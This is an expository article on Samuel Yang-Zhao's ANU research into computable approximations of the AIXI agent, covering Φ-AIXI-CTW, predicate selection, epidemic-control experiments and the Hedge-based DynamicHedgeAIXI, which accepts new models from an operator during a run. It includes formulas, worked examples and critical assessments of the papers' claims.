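# Samuel Yang-Zhao: Doctoral Research at the Australian National University on General Reinforcement Learning Agents

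## Yang-Zhao's career and the problem he works on

Samuel Yang-Zhao is a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He works on general reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward in environments where the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. His two papers on agent design start from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI as Hutter defined it, so Yang-Zhao and his co-authors build agents that keep its outline but replace the uncomputable parts with computable ones.

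### The public record

The ANU School of Computing directory listed Yang-Zhao as a PhD student on 29 June 2026. His supervisor is Kee Siong Ng, who credited a new conference paper to "my two PhD students Samuel Yang-Zhao and Tianyu Wang" in an October 2022 blog post, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI using Logical State Abstractions* (Ng, 2022). In a second post, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Ng, 2023), Ng credited another paper to "my phd student" without giving a name, and Yang-Zhao is that paper's first author. Ng's ANU staff profile, *Kee Siong Ng*, still listed both students in August 2026, but it is weaker evidence of current enrolment because the June directory does not list Wang.

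Beyond this the record is nearly empty. No thesis, earlier degree, public talk or later post has come to light, and neither has the date on which he began his doctorate. He was publishing with Hutter by 2019, but that does not settle what stage of his studies he had reached. The index page ML Anthology's *Yang-Zhao, Samuel* has four papers:

- Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Sultan Javed Majeed (2019), *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-like Methods to Converge*, at the IJCAI conference.
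- Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, at the NeurIPS conference.
- Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2024), *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, at the AAAI conference.
- Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The index omits two other papers he co-wrote, one on tracking epidemics and one on the harm that agents cause each other. All three conferences are selective. AAAI accepted 2,342 of 9,862 submissions in 2024, according to Hutter's *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*.

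Ng is an associate professor in ANU's Software Innovation Institute, with more than twenty years of experience in areas such as cyber security, healthcare fraud and the detection of money laundering. His stated interests include approximations of AIXI, privacy technologies and reasoning in higher-order logic, all of which recur in his student's papers. Hutter writes in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* that he is an honorary professor at ANU and a senior staff researcher at Google DeepMind in London, where he moved in 2019. He co-wrote the first and third papers on the list, but no source found so far identifies him as a second supervisor. In *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, another page of his site, he tells applicants that he can co-supervise new PhD students only in exceptional circumstances. This doesn't show what he arranged with students who started earlier.

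### What AIXI computes

Ng's 2022 post opens with the claim that AIXI solved artificial intelligence "as a well-defined mathematical problem" years ago. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because intelligence here means earning as much reward as possible in an unknown environment, regardless of how much computation that takes.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe the setting as a repeating cycle in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, together called a percept. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. Mathematically, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of percepts, given the actions. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each history. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of future cycles, called the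 horizon.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything that matters for predicting what comes next. A chess position nearly meets this assumption, but a patient's temperature this morning does not, because the patient's outlook also depends on which drugs they took last week. General reinforcement learning drops the assumption, so the agent has to work out which parts of the past matter.

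AIXI's answer fits on one line. At time *t*, with a plan that runs to cycle *T*, it takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{or_t} \cdots \max_{a_T} \sum_{or_T} [r_t + \cdots + r_T] \sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}_U} 2^{-K(\rho)}\, \rho(or_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The symbol ρ stands for one candidate environment, and the last term is the probability that ρ assigns to a whole run of observations and rewards, from the first cycle to the last one in the plan. Because the run includes the past, a candidate that gave low probability to what has already happened has little weight in the plan, so the formula needs no separate step for learning.

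The factor 2^-K(ρ) is the prior, the weight a candidate has before any evidence arrives. K(ρ) is the candidate's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The prior formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler candidates more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30.

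The sum over ρ runs across 𝓜ᵤ, which is roughly the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. These environments are called enumerable chronological semimeasures. "Chronological" means that percepts cannot depend on future actions, and "semimeasure" means that the probabilities may add up to less than one. The sum is a Bayesian mixture, a single prediction that is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

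The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect between now and the horizon. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts received by then. Computer scientists call this pattern expectimax. The outermost "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

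An equivalent version of the formula uses programs instead of probabilities. It runs every program on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It keeps the programs whose output matches the history exactly and gives each one of length *l* the weight 2^-*l*. Learning in this version consists only of discarding each program once it produces a wrong output.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", partly because K cannot be computed exactly. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify which ones. A computer can get closer to the right values by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how far off its estimates still are. The expectimax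 search also requires a lot of computation. With four actions and ten possible percepts, a plan of six cycles has 40⁶ branches, or about 4.1 billion.

### A mixture of two models

Two models are enough to show how the mixture learns. Suppose a lamp is either on or off in each cycle, whatever the agent does. Model A always gives "on" a probability of 0.5 and takes 2 bits to describe. Model B always gives "on" a probability of 0.9 and takes 4 bits. Their priors are 2^-2 and 2^-4, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. The lamp is then on for four cycles in a row. After each cycle, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights.

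| Times the lamp has come on | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability of "on" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The simpler model leads at first but loses its lead by the third observation. The ranking could still change. If the lamp stayed off in the fifth cycle, A would rise back to about 0.66, because B gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1.

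In each cycle, the agent can now choose between a bet that pays 1 if the lamp comes on and a sure payment of 0.7. If it looks only one cycle ahead, it takes the sure payment for the first three cycles, while the mixture's probability for the lamp coming on is below 0.7, and bets from the fourth cycle on. AIXI chooses in the same way, but with infinitely many models and a longer horizon.

Hutter proved a bound on the total prediction error of such a mixture. The error in each cycle is the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the true probability and the mixture's probability, averaged over the histories that the true environment would produce. For any model in the class, the total error over all cycles is at most the natural logarithm of one over that model's prior weight, plus the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how much worse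 it predicts the whole sequence than the true environment would. The model with the smallest sum of these two terms gives the tightest bound.

If the lamp does come on nine times in ten, model B is exact and its divergence is zero. The mixture's total error then cannot exceed the logarithm of 1/0.2, about 1.61, however long the agent runs, so at most 160 cycles can have an error above 0.01. Under AIXI's own prior, the limit is about 0.69 for each bit of the true environment's shortest program, or roughly 693 for a program of 1,000 bits. Because this limit is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

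The theorem covers only predictions for the actions the agent takes. The mixture can stay wrong indefinitely about an action the agent never tries, but trying every action can be dangerous. Aslanides, in *Roger the robot :)*, an online introduction to AIXI and its relatives, points to environments with traps from which an agent may never recover, and traces many of the field's negative results to them. The bound also depends on the class containing a good model. If every model misses something that keeps affecting the percepts, the divergence can grow without limit, and the guarantee no longer holds. AIXI avoids this second problem by including every computable environment, but this also makes it incomputable. Anyone who wants a working version has to choose a smaller class, which leaves some environments out.

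### The first working approximation

Joel Veness, Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver made the first such choice. They circulated their agent in 2009 and published it as *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which ML Anthology's page *Ng, Kee Siong* lists under the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* for 2011. In a shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues wrote that it had been unclear until then whether the theory could guide the design of practical algorithms. More than a decade later, Yang-Zhao and colleagues still called this agent the most direct approximation so far and took it as their starting point.

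The five researchers replaced two parts of the formula. One was the mixture over all programs, which they replaced with context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. It uses prediction trees that check the most recent bits of the history one at a time. The values of those bits lead to a leaf, which holds counts of how often a 0 or a 1 has followed that pattern. With at most two bits of context there are five such trees: one that ignores the past, one that checks only the last bit, and three that also check the bit before it in one or both cases. There are 26 trees at depth three, 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth five. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them, yet the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth, because the trees share branches and a new bit changes the counts along a single path. Each tree's prior weight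 halves with every bit in its description, so simpler trees still get more weight, and a computer can calculate this measure of length.

The other replacement was ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that the agent uses for planning instead of the full expectimax search. It simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. In each simulation, the agent draws percepts from the mixture and picks actions that led to high rewards in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It estimates an action's value as the average reward that follows it. The designer can limit the number of simulations so that the agent acts within a time limit, but fewer simulations give a rougher estimate.

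More computing time can recover the accuracy lost by planning through simulation, but it cannot remove the limits of the smaller model class. Every tree in the mixture describes an *n*-Markov environment, in which the next percept depends only on the last *n* cycles. If an infection shows its effects after twenty days and the window covers ten, no tree in the class can connect the infection to its effects, however much data the agent has.

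Lengthening the window is a poor remedy because a full tree of depth 20 has over a million leaves, and each needs its own observations before its counts are informative. The problem is worse when each observation contains many bits. If an observation uses one bit per person to record whether each of 1,000 people is infected, a context of 100 bits covers at most a tenth of one day's data. Whether more than 10 per cent of those people are infected may well decide what the agent should do, but a tree that branches on individual bits cannot represent this test compactly. Φ-AIXI-CTW, the agent that Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng presented in 2022, uses trees that branch directly on yes-or-no questions of this kind.

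## The 2022 agent: choosing what to notice in a long history

Yang-Zhao and Wang contributed equally to *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. The paper's agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, reduces its history to the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, learns to predict rewards from those answers, and plans by simulating possible futures. Its learning and planning methods are adapted from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Veness, Ng and colleagues. The new agent adds a way to choose the questions.

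### From a history to a state

A predicate is a function that takes the whole history *h* and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A list of *n* predicates defines a state abstraction:

$$\phi(h) = (p_1(h), \ldots, p_n(h))$$

The result is a string of *n* bits, however long the history is. If two histories give the same answers, the agent treats them as the same state.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues write their predicates in higher-order logic, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as inputs. This lets them build complicated questions from simple parts. One predicate for controlling an epidemic has four parts:

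$$\mathit{NaiveInfectionRate}_{t,\nu} \circ \mathit{Encode}_5 \circ \mathit{Bit}_i \circ (=1)$$

From left to right, these functions estimate the infection rate in a group of people ν, sort it into one of 32 equal buckets, take one binary digit of the bucket's number, and check whether that digit is 1. If the buckets cover rates from 0 to 1, a rate of 0.40 falls into bucket 12, which is 01100 in binary. The first digit is 1 if the rate is at least one half, and further digits narrow the range.

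The agent evaluates predicates against a background theory, a set of facts and rules that experts supply. For an epidemic, the theory includes an approximate map of who meets whom and the form of the equations that govern the disease, but not their parameters. A rewrite system generates many predicates from the building blocks.

Predicates can also depend on events from any point in the past. In Jackpot, one of the paper's test games, the useful predicates count the cycles since the start and check whether the total is a multiple of some number. A tree that covers only the last *n* cycles cannot use that total.

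### The selection cost

Every subset of the available predicates defines a different abstraction, so the agent needs a way to rank them. The authors adapt a criterion that Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for automating a job that designers had done by hand. It measures how many bits it takes to write down the agent's experience. An outcome to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions produce a shorter code. Hutter's cost has three terms:

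$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi) = CL(s \mid a) + CL(r \mid s, a) + CL(\phi)$$

*CL* stands for code length. The terms are the code lengths of the state sequence given the actions, the rewards given the states and actions, and the abstraction itself. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) justifies the first term by arguing that rewards depend on states, so a full description must include both.

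Yang-Zhao and colleagues drop the code length of the states and keep only *CL*(*r*|*s*,*a*) + *CL*(φ). They defend this with a small counter-example. An environment shows one of two observations and repeats the previous one 90 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 can arrive only when the observation changes, and then only with probability 0.1. One abstraction records whether the observation has just changed. The other puts every history into a single state and so records nothing. Over a long run, they cost the following number of bits per cycle:

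| | Records a change | Records nothing |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.47 | 0 |
| Rewards | 0.047 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.517 | 0.08 |

Hutter's cost favours the useless abstraction because its states are trivial to predict. When the cost leaves out the states, the informative abstraction wins by 0.047 to 0.08. Yang-Zhao and co-authors expect the problem to be worse when rewards are rare, since failing to predict a rare reward adds very few bits.

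The counter-example supports a narrow point because actions have no effect in its environment, so the better abstraction improves the agent's predictions without helping it earn more reward. Dropping the states from the criterion also has a drawback, which the paper partly acknowledges when it describes the missing term as a regulariser that makes the resulting model easier to learn. An agent that plans ten steps ahead has to predict ten changes of state, and the shortened criterion does not favour states that make this easy.

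### The feature filter

For the epidemic task, the authors generated 1,489 predicates. These have about 10⁴⁴⁸ subsets, too many to compare, so a filter first reduces the predicates to a few dozen.

The filter looks for combinations of state and action that make a particular reward unusually likely. It divides each reward's probability by the probability of all the others and checks whether this ratio exceeds a threshold *D*. An abstraction is "*D*-sharp" if every reward has at least one state and action where the ratio reaches *D*. The threshold must be higher than the reward's overall ratio but can otherwise be low, which helps keep rare rewards from being overlooked. A reward that occurs in 5 per cent of cycles has an overall ratio of about 0.05. A standard classifier could be right 95 per cent of the time without ever predicting that reward, but a threshold of 0.2 would pick out a state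 where it occurs in one cycle out of five.

This test gives each combination of state and action a 1 or a 0. The filter stores the results in a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, and removes each question whose two branches lead to identical results. In the paper's example, a rule returns 1 only when the answers to the first and third of three questions are both yes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, its outputs for the answers 000 to 111 are 00000101. When the first answer is yes, the remaining outputs are 0101, which is 01 twice, so the second question makes no difference and the filter removes it.

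Yang-Zhao and colleagues run the reduction on many random subsets of the predicates, a method they call Random Forest-BDD (RF-BDD), because they say a poor ordering can leave more predicates in the diagram than necessary. In a complete table, however, the order affects only the size of the reduced diagram, not which predicates remain. The small subsets may matter more because they keep the tables manageable, since eight predicates define 256 states while the full pool defines 2¹⁴⁸⁹.

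The last step is a vote. A predicate receives a vote each time it survives a reduction, and the filter divides its votes by the number of subsets that included it. The filter keeps predicates above a set share and merges the lists for the different rewards. The two main epidemic experiments used 500 subsets of eight predicates and a threshold of 0.9, but the authors do not specify whether the threshold applied to the reward ratio or to the vote. In one round of 500 draws, a predicate appears in only 2.7 subsets on average, and about 7 per cent of the pool never appears. Such small samples could explain some of the odd choices that the authors later found among the selected predicates.

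### Context tree weighting over predicates

The surviving predicates become the branching points of the agent's prediction trees. A leaf that has counted *a* zeros and *b* ones gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

This formula is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. An empty leaf gives 0.5, and a leaf that has counted one 0 and four 1s gives 0.75.

Context tree weighting then averages over all the trees. At each node, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to asking the next question:

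$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{no}} \times P_{\text{yes}}$$

Suppose there is one predicate, and over eight cycles a 1 followed each of the four yes answers and a 0 followed each of the four no answers. The tree that uses the predicate gives this sequence a probability of about 0.075, and the tree that ignores it gives about 0.001. The trees started with equal weights, so the tree with the predicate now has 98.6 per cent of the total weight.

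The tree counts are the same as for trees that branch on bits. A tree of depth *D* or less is either a single leaf or a question with two smaller trees below it, so each count is the square of the previous one, plus one:

| Depth *D* | Number of trees | 2^(2^*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 26 | 256 |
| 4 | 677 | 65,536 |

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* gives the number of models as 2^(2^*D*). The exact count is well below this, but it also grows doubly exponentially in *D*, roughly as 1.5^(2^*D*).

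Φ-AIXI-CTW uses a separate context tree for each bit of the next state and reward. The first tree branches on the current state and the action, and later trees also branch on the bits the agent has already predicted. With 34 predicates and four bits for the action, the first tree has 38 levels. A complete tree of that depth would have about 275 billion leaves, but each new bit updates only one path.

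Since the trees contain only the current state and action, the predicates must capture anything the agent needs from earlier in the history. Their order also matters, because every tree tests them in the same sequence. Even if only the fifth predicate is relevant, a tree must first split on the four before it, which spreads the data across 32 leaves instead of two. The authors prove a version of Hutter's error bound for the agent's reward predictions, which likewise guarantees fast learning only if the chosen predicates can describe the environment.

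### Planning

Like the 2009 agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW plans with ρUCT, but the nodes of its search tree represent states instead of full histories. Histories never repeat, so the 2009 agent had to discard all or most of its tree after each real action. States do recur, so Φ-AIXI-CTW can keep its nodes and their value estimates for as long as it runs, which greatly reduces the number of simulations it needs per step. However, these estimates are averages that include simulations from earlier, less accurate versions of its model.

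### Four small tests

Yang-Zhao and colleagues compared Φ-AIXI-CTW with two methods that build a decision tree of states as they learn. U-Tree, from 1996, splits a state when a statistical test finds a significant difference in the estimated values of actions. PARSS-DT, from 2017, splits a state when the resulting values are far enough apart. Both started with the same predicates as Φ-AIXI-CTW. Three of the four tests had pools of 1,000 predicates, including useless ones such as a random bit.

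| Test | What the agent has to notice | U-Tree | PARSS-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | Did well | Learned slowly |
| Stop Heist | Frequent visits by a suspect make a bank robbery more likely | Did well | Did well |
| Jackpot | Bets pay off on multiples of certain numbers | Did poorly | Did poorly |
| Taxi | The bits of the latest observation | Did poorly | Did poorly |

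Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both methods on every test. The authors suggest that Jackpot and Taxi need more predicates at once, and that the other two methods can make spurious splits that leave too many states to learn about.

The tests vary in difficulty. In Stop Heist, the agent loses 100 points for ignoring a robbery, gains 100 for stopping one, and loses 1 for a false alarm. Intervening is therefore better whenever the chance of a robbery is above about 0.5 per cent, so an agent could do well without tracking the suspect closely. The Taxi test uses a 2-by-5 grid without inner walls instead of the usual 5-by-5 grid, partly to make all three methods less sensitive to their settings.

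### Controlling an epidemic

The main experiment simulates a disease on a contact network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from an email dataset. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. These four conditions alone allow about 10⁶⁸² arrangements. The agent cannot observe anyone's condition directly, because it receives only a positive test result, a negative one or none for each person.

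The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one of five bands of the population, or quarantine the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. People are ranked by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Quarantine cuts all of a person's links for one step, while vaccination lasts for the rest of the episode.

A susceptible person with *k* infectious contacts becomes exposed with probability

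$$\frac{1 - (1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

Here β is the transmission rate and ω is the person's immunity level, which starts at 1. The experiments used a weak vaccine that raises ω to 2 after one dose and 4 after two, and a strong one that raises it to 10 and then 20. With three infectious contacts and β = 0.2, the value that *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* lists for this task, the numerator is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. An unvaccinated person therefore has a 48.8 per cent risk in that step. Two doses reduce it to 12.2 per cent with the weak vaccine and 2.4 per cent with the strong one.

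The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\lambda \times \text{positive tests} - \text{cost of the last action}$$

The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each person it quarantines and 0.5 for each person it vaccinates, so quarantining a fifth of the network carries a penalty of about 227 per step. Ending the epidemic adds a reward of 2 per person, or 2,266 in total. The weight λ sets the penalty for a positive test, and at λ = 10 one positive test is penalized as much as quarantining ten people for a step. Episodes end after 1,000 steps if the disease is still spreading.

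In two of their six experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced RF-BDD with standard Random Forest selection, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and ranks predicates by how much they help. The researchers kept the top thirty.

| Experiment | λ | Vaccine | Selection | Predicates kept | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Weak | RF-BDD | 34 | Quarantined almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly |
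| 2 | 10 | Strong | RF-BDD | 23 | Mostly vaccinated, with some quarantines, and ended it less quickly |
| 3 | 10 | Weak | Random Forest | 30 | No clear pattern, and rewards fell |
| 4 | 10 | Strong | Random Forest | 30 | No clear pattern, and rewards fell |
| 5 | 1 | Weak | RF-BDD | 29 | No clear pattern, but better than random |
| 6 | 1 | Strong | RF-BDD | 34 | Did nothing most of the time |

The agent's behavior varied sensibly between settings. It vaccinated more when the vaccine was strong and infections carried a large penalty, and it intervened less when the penalty was small. In separate comparisons at λ = 1, it outperformed U-Tree and PARSS-DT with each vaccine, and neither of those methods improved during training.

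The two selection methods kept different predicates. Across its four experiments, RF-BDD kept 12 per cent of the predicates about the current infection rate and 9 per cent of those about its latest change, but under 2 per cent of those about how often the agent had recently used each action. Random Forest kept none about the change in infections but all eight about trends in reward. The authors think this difference probably accounts for the gap in results, since the direction of an epidemic helps to predict its next state.

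RF-BDD also kept a few predicates that detect particular sequences of actions. The authors found no useful pattern in them and took them as a sign that the filter is imperfect.

Neither method kept any of the 20 predicates that used a particle filter. This technique estimates who is infected by running many simulated copies of the epidemic, here 100, and giving more weight to those that match the test results. In a problem this large, a few copies can end up with nearly all the weight, which makes the estimates poor. These predicates were the most ambitious attempt to draw on the whole history. Most of the predicates that were kept describe the current infection rate, its last change or the agent's recent actions, so the epidemic results are weak evidence that the agent can use distant events.

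The authors report that only Experiment 1 may have produced optimal behaviour. In Experiment 2, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, which brought no benefit and incurred a penalty of about 113 per step for each band. It had learned that vaccinating was valuable at a given infection rate, so it vaccinated whenever that rate recurred. More training could not have fixed the error, because even the full pool of predicates lacked the information needed to identify people who were already fully vaccinated. The authors expect that better expert knowledge would fix it.

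### Two claims about the agent

In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues called Φ-AIXI-CTW the "richest, direct approximation of AIXI known to date". Veness and colleagues had already used the word "direct" for their own agent. The word is fair for Φ-AIXI-CTW because the agent still averages over models, favouring simple ones, and still searches for the action with the highest expected reward.

The word "richest" accurately describes the language in which designers can write predicates. Ng wrote in his blog post that the models now extend to "essentially all (efficiently) computable functions", but added that this makes selection difficult, a problem the team solves heuristically. Any single run covers far less, because the mixture contains only trees over the 23 to 34 predicates that the filter kept. If the filter discards a necessary predicate, the exact average over the remaining trees cannot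 restore it. The size of the trees is not the main advance either, since the agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* already used up to 96 bits of context.

The experiments do not show that the richer language produces a better agent than its predecessor. The 2022 paper includes no comparison with the agent built by Veness and his co-authors, although they had released their code and had also used biased rock-paper-scissors as a test. The appendices add Experiments 5 and 6 but no other competing methods, so the new agent is never compared with a neural-network learner or with a fixed rule such as permanent quarantine, even though the policy in Experiment 1 came close to such a rule. The comparison with U-Tree and PARSS-DT mixes two effects, because those methods had to search the full pool while Φ-AIXI-CTW learned from a filtered list. In the checklist at the end of the published version,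 Yang-Zhao and colleagues state that they released no code and reported no error bars, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on chance.

The second claim is that the work provides strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents. The epidemic results give this some support, since an agent with AIXI's outline learned sensible policies in a large, partly hidden simulation, but "strong" is an overstatement. In Experiments 3 and 4, the agent used the same mixture and planner as in Experiments 1 and 2 but learned nothing useful. Its success therefore depended on a filter that does not come from AIXI and on predicates that people had designed for the task. Φ-AIXI-CTW also fixes its predicates once the filter has run at the start, so an operator who noticed the wasted vaccinations could write the missing predicate but could not give it to the agent during the run.

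## The 2024 agent: accepting new models while it runs

In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter let an operator give the agent new models during a run. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, averages the predictions of several models. Each model is a mixture of prediction trees, like the one in Φ-AIXI-CTW, and has its own list of predicates. An operator who thinks of a useful predicate can put it into a new model, and the agent then has to decide how much weight to give a model with no track record.

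### Errors that more data cannot repair

Suppose an agent has two models of a lamp. One always gives "on" a probability of 0.5, and the other always gives it 0.9. If the lamp strictly alternates between on and off, the evidence soon favours the first model, and the agent keeps giving a probability of 0.5 to an outcome that is certain. More cycles only make the agent more confident in this poor model. A third model that predicts the opposite of the last outcome would fix the problem, but the agent has no way to add it.

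Every working approximation of AIXI is exposed to this problem, because each starts with a limited set of models.

### Hedge and experts who abstain

DynamicHedgeAIXI combines its models with a variant of Hedge, a standard algorithm for merging the forecasts of several experts. Each expert *i* starts with a weight νᵢ and incurs a loss after every outcome. Once its losses add up to *Lᵢ*, its weight is

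$$w_i = \nu_i e^{-\eta L_i}$$

The learning rate η controls how fast losses reduce the weight. Hedge's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

Yang-Zhao and his co-authors use log loss, under which an expert that gave the outcome a probability of *p* loses −ln *p*. If η is 1, each outcome multiplies the expert's weight by *p*, as in Bayes' rule. If ten experts start with equal weight, Hedge's total log loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than ln 10, or about 2.3, for any sequence of outcomes, however long.

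Basic Hedge needs a forecast from every expert at every step. Yoav Freund and colleagues extended the setting in 1997 to experts who may abstain, and in 2009 Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk handled them simply, by treating an absent expert as if it had made the same forecast as the algorithm. This leaves the average unchanged, and the absent expert incurs the algorithm's loss for that step.

### The weight of a newcomer

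A new model can count as an expert who has abstained since the start. Its total loss on arrival is then the agent's own cumulative loss *L*, and its weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \nu e^{-\eta L}$$

An earlier algorithm, GrowingHedge, uses this rule for a set of experts that only grows. The 2024 version, DynamicHedge, also removes models, because a computer can run only a limited number at once, and it never brings a removed model back.

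If η = 1 and ν = 1, and two models have accumulated log losses of 2 and 4, their weights are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. The agent initially weighted both models equally, so the probability it assigned to its observations so far is the average of these two numbers, 0.077. Its own log loss is −ln 0.077, or about 2.57. The operator now replaces the worse model with a new one.

| | Weight of the newcomer | Newcomer's share | Share of the surviving model |
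|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer enters by the DynamicHedge rule | 0.077 | 36% | 64% |
| Newcomer inherits the old model's weight | 0.018 | 12% | 88% |

The gap is much larger in a long run. If the old model lost 0.01 more per step than the leader, its total loss would be 40 higher after 4,000 steps, and its weight would be less than 10⁻¹⁷ of the leader's. A new model that inherited this weight and then lost 0.01 less per step than the leader would need another 4,000 steps to match the leader's weight. Under the DynamicHedge rule, with ten models and nearly all the weight on the leader, the first new model starts with about one eleventh of the total weight and matches the leader's in about 230 steps.

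Models added later start with less weight. As long as the discarded models had almost no weight, each new model's initial share is one divided by the number of models the agent has ever had, so the twentieth replacement starts with about 3 per cent. An agent that has replaced many models is therefore slower to rely on a new one, but a bad new model also does less damage.

### From predictions to actions

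The agent scores each model only on how well it predicts the reward from the previous state, the action and the new state. This keeps a model from gaining weight by predicting details that are irrelevant to reward. However, a model can also score well when the new state reveals the reward, even if the model could not have predicted that state. Such a model would be poor for planning.

The agent plans separately with each model, using Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the value of every available action. It averages these estimates using the models' weights and takes the action with the highest average. AIXI instead makes a single plan against the whole mixture, so its plan accounts for what it will learn along the way.

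The difference matters when gaining information reduces the agent's reward. Suppose a reward of 10 is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. It gives equal weight to two models, one that places the reward behind the left door and one that places it behind the right. A test that reveals the correct door reduces the reward by 1, and waiting a cycle reduces it by 0.1. Neither model includes any uncertainty about the door, so under both, waiting is worth 9.9 and testing is worth 9, while opening either door now averages 5 across the two models. The agent waits, repeats the calculation and waits again. AIXI would run the test because it takes into account that it would still be uncertain after waiting. DynamicHedgeAIXI relies on random actions to escape from such situations, and these are frequent at first and rarer over time.

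### A bound on the agent's estimates

The main theorem limits the total squared error of the agent's value estimates:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(V_\xi - V_{\mu_t})^2\right] \le 4kH^3 r_{\max}^2 \log|\bar{M}_T|$$

- *T* is the number of steps in the run, and 𝔼 is an average over possible histories.
- *V_ξ* is the agent's estimate of the reward from now until the horizon, averaged over its models.
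- *V_μt* is the reward to expect in the true environment at step *t* from following the plan of the model that matches it.
- *k* is the number of times the true environment changes.
- *H* is the horizon, in steps.
- *r*_max is the largest possible reward in one step.
- |*M̄_T*| is the number of different models the agent has had, including those it has dropped.

The definition of *k* needs a small correction, and it is safer to count the stretches between changes than the changes themselves. The proof adds up one term for each stretch, and counting changes would give a bound of zero for an environment that never changed.

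With five stretches, a horizon of 10, rewards from 0 to 1 and 30 models, the bound on the total squared error is about 68,000. The squared error in one step cannot exceed 100, and the bound is no tighter than this limit for roughly the first 680 steps. By step 100,000, it limits the average squared error to 0.68, or a typical error of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average shrinks toward zero only if changes become rarer over time.

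The theorem assumes that the true environment is always one of the agent's current models, and that whenever it changes, it changes to a model that has just arrived. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter present the result as a comparison with the best available sequence of models, but the formula averages over histories generated by that sequence. The assumption doesn't fit the problem they set out to solve, in which every available model may be wrong. In their epidemic task, the disease follows the same rules throughout, and nothing suggests that any model built from 20 predicates matches those rules exactly.

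Hedge's own guarantee holds without this condition. Over the time a model is active, the agent's total loss in predicting rewards exceeds that model's by at most log|*M̄_T*|, or 3.4 with 30 models. This bound covers predictions for the actions the agent actually takes. Neither result limits how much reward the agent misses by choosing bad actions.

### Experiments with a simulated operator

Yang-Zhao and his co-authors prepared a list of informative predicates for each task and a list of uninformative ones, which included random bits and noisy copies of the informative predicates. In the experiments, a program built each new model by sampling from both lists, with no human operator involved. The informative share started at 5 per cent. Every 4,000 steps, it rose by 5 percentage points, and the agent replaced its lowest-weighted model with a new one already trained on the preceding 4,000 steps.

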